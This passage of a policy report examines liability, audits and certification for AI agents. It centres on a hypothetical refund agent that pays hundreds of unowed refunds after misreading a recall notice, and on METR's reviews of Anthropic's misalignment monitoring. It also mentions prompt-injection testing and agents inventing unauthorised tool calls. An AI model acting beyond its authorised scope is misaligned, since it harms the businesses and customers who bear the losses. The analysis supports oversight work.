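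- A manufacturer remains liable for defects in its updates, and for failing to supply a necessary safety update, while the software is under its control.
- Once a claimant has shown a plausible case, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence.
- If the defendant does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- A court can also presume a defect or its causal role if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant has shown that it is likely. The defendant can rebut this.
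- A manufacturer cannot use a contract to exclude its liability to an injured person.

The retailer could not recover any money under these rules, because only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, or lost data. Property and data that people use only for work are mostly excluded. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) likewise says that companies selling agents under their own brand are liable without fault for harm to people, but not for lost money.

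Suppose instead that the agent reads a live recall as cancelled and tells a customer that a heater is safe, and the heater burns down the customer's kitchen. The customer would most obviously sue the heater's manufacturer. If the manufacturer has gone bankrupt, the customer could try suing the agent's provider, arguing that an agent that misreads safety notices is defective. The provider would probably reply that the agent supplied only information, which the directive's recitals exclude from the definition of a product. Courts will have to decide how far that exclusion extends when the information comes from software that is itself a product.

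In such a case, the customer could use the disclosure rule to get the agent's logs, including the notice it received. But the rule covers only evidence that the defendant has kept.

The directive also needs national laws to carry it out. Januschewsky (2026) reports in *Neue Produkthaftung* that five days before the deadline, Austria's government had not yet sent its bill to parliament. A directive does not normally create obligations between private parties by itself, so Austrian consumers may have to rely on the old rules for a while.

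#### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In 2022 the Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to prove fault in claims under national law. Courts could have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presumed that a defendant's breach of duty had caused what the AI did. The directive would not have created strict liability, meaning liability without fault.

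The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. This left a gap for harms that the Product Liability Directive does not cover, such as discrimination and financial loss. A rejected applicant who suspects bias must still rely on national rules of proof, which vary by country.

Recent incidents with agents have revived the debate over AI liability rules. Brando Benifei, an Italian socialist member of the European Parliament, discusses the gaps in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, an interview with Jahangir (2026). Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that the centrist parties supporting the Commission's president disagree about whether to bring the rules back. A Green member quoted there argued that unsafe products are not considered innovative, using an exploding phone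 charger as an example.

### Following the retailer's loss

Who bears the €56,160 will depend mostly on contracts. Suppose 112 customers return the money, leaving €36,000, and the retailer claims against the support agent's provider. The retailer and provider agree that the agent misread the notice but that the retailer worded it badly, and they split the blame equally. The provider's share would be €18,000, but its standard terms limit its liability to a year's fees, or €12,000.

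| Party | Position | Recovered | Left with the retailer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 112 of the 312 repay €180 each | €20,160 | €36,000 |
| Support agent's provider | Half responsible, with liability capped at €12,000 | €12,000 | €24,000 |
| Payment vendor | Paid exactly what valid requests told it to pay | €0 | €24,000 |
| Model developer | Has no contract with the retailer | €0 | €24,000 |

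The provider may try to pass its €12,000 on to the company that developed the model, but it will probably fail because standard terms for models usually include no promise that the output is correct. The retailer pays most of what remains, although it had the least influence over how the model reads text. This is partly fair, because the retailer decided to let an agent spend money without an hourly cap.

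Different contract terms would change how the loss is divided. Without the limit on liability, the provider and the retailer would each lose €18,000. If the provider had promised that its agent would pay recall refunds only for live recalls, it might owe the whole €36,000. If the payment vendor had agreed to hold all further payments once it received 50 requests within ten minutes, and had then failed to do so, it would be responsible for every wrong refund after about the 23rd. Those 289 refunds were worth €52,020 before any customers repaid.

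A small retailer may lack the bargaining power to get such promises. ActuIA reports that JPMorgan, one of the world's largest banks, makes the client bear losses from its AI agent. A retailer in that position should assume it will bear any loss when deciding how much the agent may spend.

The retailer would have to rely on its contractual right to the vendors' records to prove any of these claims, because it cannot use the Product Liability Directive's disclosure rule.

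Contracts help outsiders even less, because outsiders never signed them. Shi and DiFranzo argue that a person affected by an agent's action may need to know only which action involved them, what authority the agent claimed, which organisation is responsible and how to get a correction. The retailer could include all of this in the message that accompanies each refund.

### Proposals for reform

Strict liability for deployers is the oldest detailed proposal in Europe. In October 2020 the European Parliament asked for a law that would make operators of high-risk AI pay for the harm it caused, up to €2 million for death or injury, even if they had not been careless. The main argument for strict liability is that victims would not have to work out which of four companies made the mistake. The deployer also chose the task and profits from it. The main argument against it is that deployers often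 can't inspect or repair the model, so they would pay for faults they couldn't prevent. The rule would change almost nothing in the refund case, because the retailer already bears most of the loss, but it would matter a great deal to a customer whose address the agent had given to a stranger.

Placing more duties on providers would do more to prevent harm than to compensate for it. A law could require every agent that can spend money or delete data to have protected logs, spending limits and a working off switch, whatever its intended use. Only providers can build these in properly, and the rule would cover the refund agent, which the AI Act's high-risk rules do not. The objection is that providers do not know how customers will use their agents, so the makers of harmless ones would face unnecessary costs. Basing the duties on the actions an agent's tools allow would meet much of this objection,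 because a provider knows whether it has connected its agent to a payment system. Of the four proposals, this one best addresses the gap in the current law.

Compulsory insurance, as for cars, would ensure that a victim gets paid even if the responsible company is bankrupt. Insurers could also demand controls, for example by charging more if an agent has no spending cap. But insurers need to know how often agents fail, which incident databases cannot show. They also face the risk that thousands of agents built on one model will make the same mistake on the same day. Some insurers want to reduce their exposure, and since January 2026, standard policy wording from Verisk, a US insurance data company, has let them exclude generative AI from general liability cover. Requiring insurance that few companies sell would effectively ban many small deployers from using agents.

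The most radical proposal is to give agents legal personhood. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause. An agent with its own assets could pay a claim directly, as a company can, and nobody would have to trace the fault to a particular business. The objection is that the agent's owner could limit payouts by deciding how much money to give it. If a retailer put €1,000 in its agent's account, claimants could collect only €1,000 in total from the agent, while the retailer kept its profits. Utah and Idaho have passed laws against recognising AI as a legal person. Compulsory insurance could pay the same claims without letting the owner limit payouts in this way.

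## Audits, certificates and public disclosure

Before insuring the retailer's support agent, an insurer would want to know whether its hourly cap, alarm and off switch exist and work. The retailer's promise isn't enough, because a retailer that never installed them could promise the same thing. Customers and business partners have the same problem and less time to investigate. They all have to rely on auditors, certificates and whatever companies publish.

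### What an outsider can check

An auditor can examine a company's management, its product or the product's behaviour. At the retailer, each would produce different evidence:

| Type of check | What the auditor does | What the auditor could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Audit of the management system | Reads the policies, interviews the head of refunds, and confirms that somebody reviews the risks on schedule | The agent has no hourly cap |
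| Audit of the product | Inspects the agent's permissions, the policy engine's rules and the log settings | The agent misreads cancelled recalls |
| Test of behaviour | Sends complaints to a copy of the agent, some about cancelled recalls, and counts the wrong refunds | The agent fails on a kind of notice that nobody tested |

Tests of behaviour give the most direct evidence, but they need a lot of cases. An agent that misreads 3% of notices still has about a one-in-20 chance of handling 100 test notices without a mistake. Fixed limits are much easier to check. A handful of attempts will show whether the policy engine holds the 28th recall refund in an hour.

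### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate means

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate means that an outside certification body has found that a company's AI management system meets the standard. ISO publishes the standard but does not certify anyone. The certificate usually lasts three years, with a shorter check each year, and covers only the scope printed on it. If the retailer had certified only the team that builds its fraud model, it could display the certificate on its website even though no auditor had looked at the refund agent.

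With the agent in scope, the auditor would check whether the retailer assesses risks, assigns responsibility and corrects its mistakes. The certificate would be good evidence that the retailer does these things, but it would not mean that anyone had tested the agent or that the off switch worked.

Certificates are still easier to find than safety test results. *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, a survey of 30 widely used agents, found only five with no documented assurance standard, counting both ISO/IEC 42001 and security standards such as SOC 2 and ISO 27001. For 25 of the 30, the developer had disclosed no results from its own safety tests.

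### AIUC-1 and its link to insurance

AIUC-1, a certification standard for agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), combines an audit with tests of the agent's behaviour. arc42's *AIUC-1* compares the standard to SOC 2, but cautions that it is a commercial initiative of one small company.

The standard covers data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and society. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, its reliability controls include testing for unauthorised tool calls, and its accountability controls include named owners, formal approvals, plans for AI failures and checks on vendors.

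Control B006, which Joshi and colleagues quote, aims to "prevent unauthorized AI agent actions". According to the newsletter Resilient Cyber, B006 covers agents that exceed their intended scope, for example by inventing a tool call. A separate control, B001, covers testing whether attackers can manipulate the agent, including through prompt injection.

The refund agent would probably pass B006 if the retailer had authorised any refund up to €200. If the retailer had authorised only refunds it owed, the auditor could ask what stops the agent from paying refunds that weren't owed. Joshi and colleagues point out that AIUC-1, like the AI RMF, sets out what a control must achieve but not how software should enforce it. The auditor therefore has to judge whether the retailer's method is good enough.

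*AIUC-1 Explained*, by Mindgard, a company that sells security tests for AI, describes the adversarial testing as continuous. AIUC itself requires less frequent testing. A certificate lasts a year, and the company holding it must repeat the technical tests at least every three months, which is still far more often than most audits take place.

AIUC also arranges insurance for agents and uses the audits and tests to assess the risk. This gives it a reason to want accurate tests, since an insurer that covers badly controlled agents pays for their mistakes. But AIUC also gains when more companies adopt its standard, which gives it a reason to keep the tests easy enough to pass. The insurance makes the certificate more credible only if whoever profits from certification also bears a real share of the losses.

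In comments to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, AIUC agreed that AI carries a risk of correlated outcomes, such as many agents making the same mistake at once. If 500 insured retailers used the same model and each lost €56,160 on the same day, the claims would total about €28 million.

### What developers disclose

Most buyers have only public information about AI agents, and *The 2025 AI Agent Index* is the most careful survey of it. The researchers narrowed 95 candidates to 30 general-purpose agents: 12 chat products, five browser agents and 13 business platforms. They looked for 45 pieces of information about each in documentation, websites, demonstrations and papers. A second person reviewed every entry, and the developers had four weeks to send corrections, but only four of the 30 gave substantive comments.

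| What the researchers found | Agents out of 30 |
|---|---|
| A documented way to pause or stop the agent | 20 |
| Autonomous operation with no documented way to stop it | 4 |
| Detailed records of actions that users can see | 10 |
| No monitoring of usage, or only a notice when the user reaches a limit | 12 |
| No documented guardrails against harmful actions | 9 |
| A safety report on the agent itself, not just its model | 4 |
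| Documented testing by a third party | 3 |

The index had eight safety fields for each agent, and 135 of the 240 entries were blank. The business platforms, which a retailer would be most likely to buy, did worst, with 66% of entries blank, compared with 44% for the chat products. On some of these platforms, a customer can't stop one agent without stopping all of them, so a retailer might hesitate to shut off the agent handling refunds.

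A blank entry means the researchers found nothing public, so a developer may have good controls that it has never described. The researchers also did not test the agents, so the controls that developers do describe may work badly. The figures date from 31 December 2025, so some products will have changed. But a retailer comparing vendors would have found the same blanks, and would have had to ask each vendor privately and trust the answers.

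### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Outsiders have looked much more closely at a few of the largest developers. METR, the non-profit evaluation group that received Anthropic's transcripts, has reviewed several of the company's assessments of its own models.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, meaning aims or behaviour that their developer did not intend. Anthropic considers it unlikely that the models have strong hidden capabilities, and very unlikely that they are severely misaligned in ways it has failed to notice. It also argues that if a model did misbehave, monitoring and restrictions on its actions would probably prevent the worst outcomes. An appendix describes the monitoring, much of which happens after the model has acted.

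In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk was probably low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They put much less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Their main reason is worrying because limited capability, unlike the other safeguards, weakens with each new model.

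Jurkovic and colleagues also read examples that the company had left out of the published report, and concluded from them that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anyone who read only the published report would have been too optimistic about monitoring, the control that matters most for accountability at runtime.

METR based its review only on Anthropic's internal report and did not inspect the monitoring systems. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it, but did neither. METR made only minor changes after hearing the company's comments.

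### What access an auditor needs

Anthropic has since given METR more access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team would have access similar to an employee's, and argued that evaluators need expertise and independence, which includes holding no shares in the company they evaluate. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six team members received company equipment and workspace, and that Anthropic can still require redactions of some sensitive findings. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026), a Japanese article by 春夏冬, reports that Anthropic gave up its veto over publishing the risk analysis.

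The first results, in November, showed how much the company's remaining power to redact matters. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose that evidence had been redacted, but readers cannot check the reasoning.

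METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on a private version of Anthropic's report and extensive internal data, and this access changed what METR could conclude. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

The retailer's auditor would need less, but more than written policies. The auditor should be able to search the complete log instead of a sample. A random sample of 60 of the year's 1.46 million refunds would have only about a 1.3% chance of including any of the 312 wrong ones, while a search for unusually busy ten-minute periods would find them almost immediately. The auditor would also need a test copy of the agent, the history of changes to the rules, and the payment vendor's records. Permission to report a failure to the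 insurer matters just as much, because otherwise the retailer could conceal it.

### The White House Accord

Outside audits of the largest AI developers are now a political commitment in the United States. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the accord's commitments as voluntary. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that they cover internal controls, audits and board oversight.

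The Accord had no deadlines until December, when the companies agreed on some with the government's AI task force. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that no date has been set for the auditors to finish.

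The deadlines are in a slightly odd order, since an auditor could start work a month before the company has standards to audit against. The companies also write those standards themselves. Basu (2026) summed up the terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." These terms may change, as the White House is considering whether to make the framework binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

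The Accord mainly covers developers and places no duties on the retailer. The retailer might benefit indirectly, because nearly all the agents in the index run on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. But an auditor at one of those companies would examine the model and the developer's safeguards, and would have no reason to check whether a retailer had capped its refunds.

### Whether audits deserve trust

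Companies usually choose and pay their own auditors, so an auditor that fails too many clients may lose business. Evaluators can also depend on a company in other ways. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic, and has no authority that the company cannot revoke. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those companies' employees. Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR.

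METR's record is a partial answer. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* had already concluded that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion. An evaluator who wanted only to please the company would be unlikely to publish that. But Gyges is right about authority. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, though a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor the way a company can dismiss an evaluator. Letting an insurer or a regulator choose the auditor would help, as would requiring a company to explain publicly why it dismissed one.

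Audits also go out of date. Joshi and colleagues describe a pattern in financial services where staff gradually relax an agent's approval requirements and raise its limits, leaving a powerful system governed by rules written for a cautious pilot project. The retailer could pass an audit in January with a refund limit of €50, raise the limit to €200 in March and still display the certificate in December. Testing every three months would reduce the time a certificate could be out of date, but not eliminate it. A better certificate would list the model version, tools and limits that the auditor examined, and would lapse when any of them changed significantly. The retailer's change log could automatically trigger a new check.

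Another worry is that certificates reward paperwork. HubSpot's agent platform, one of the case studies in the index, has several compliance certifications, and an outside firm has tested its security. The researchers found no published method or results for that test.

Paperwork has some value in cleaning up after a mistake, but a company can often earn the same certificate whether its controls work well or badly. Auditors could fix much of this by publishing measurements. For the retailer, an auditor could plant a cancelled recall in the test copy without warning the staff, then count the refunds issued before someone stopped the agent. An insurer setting a price could do much more with a result of 78 refunds and €14,040 than with a statement that the retailer has an incident procedure.
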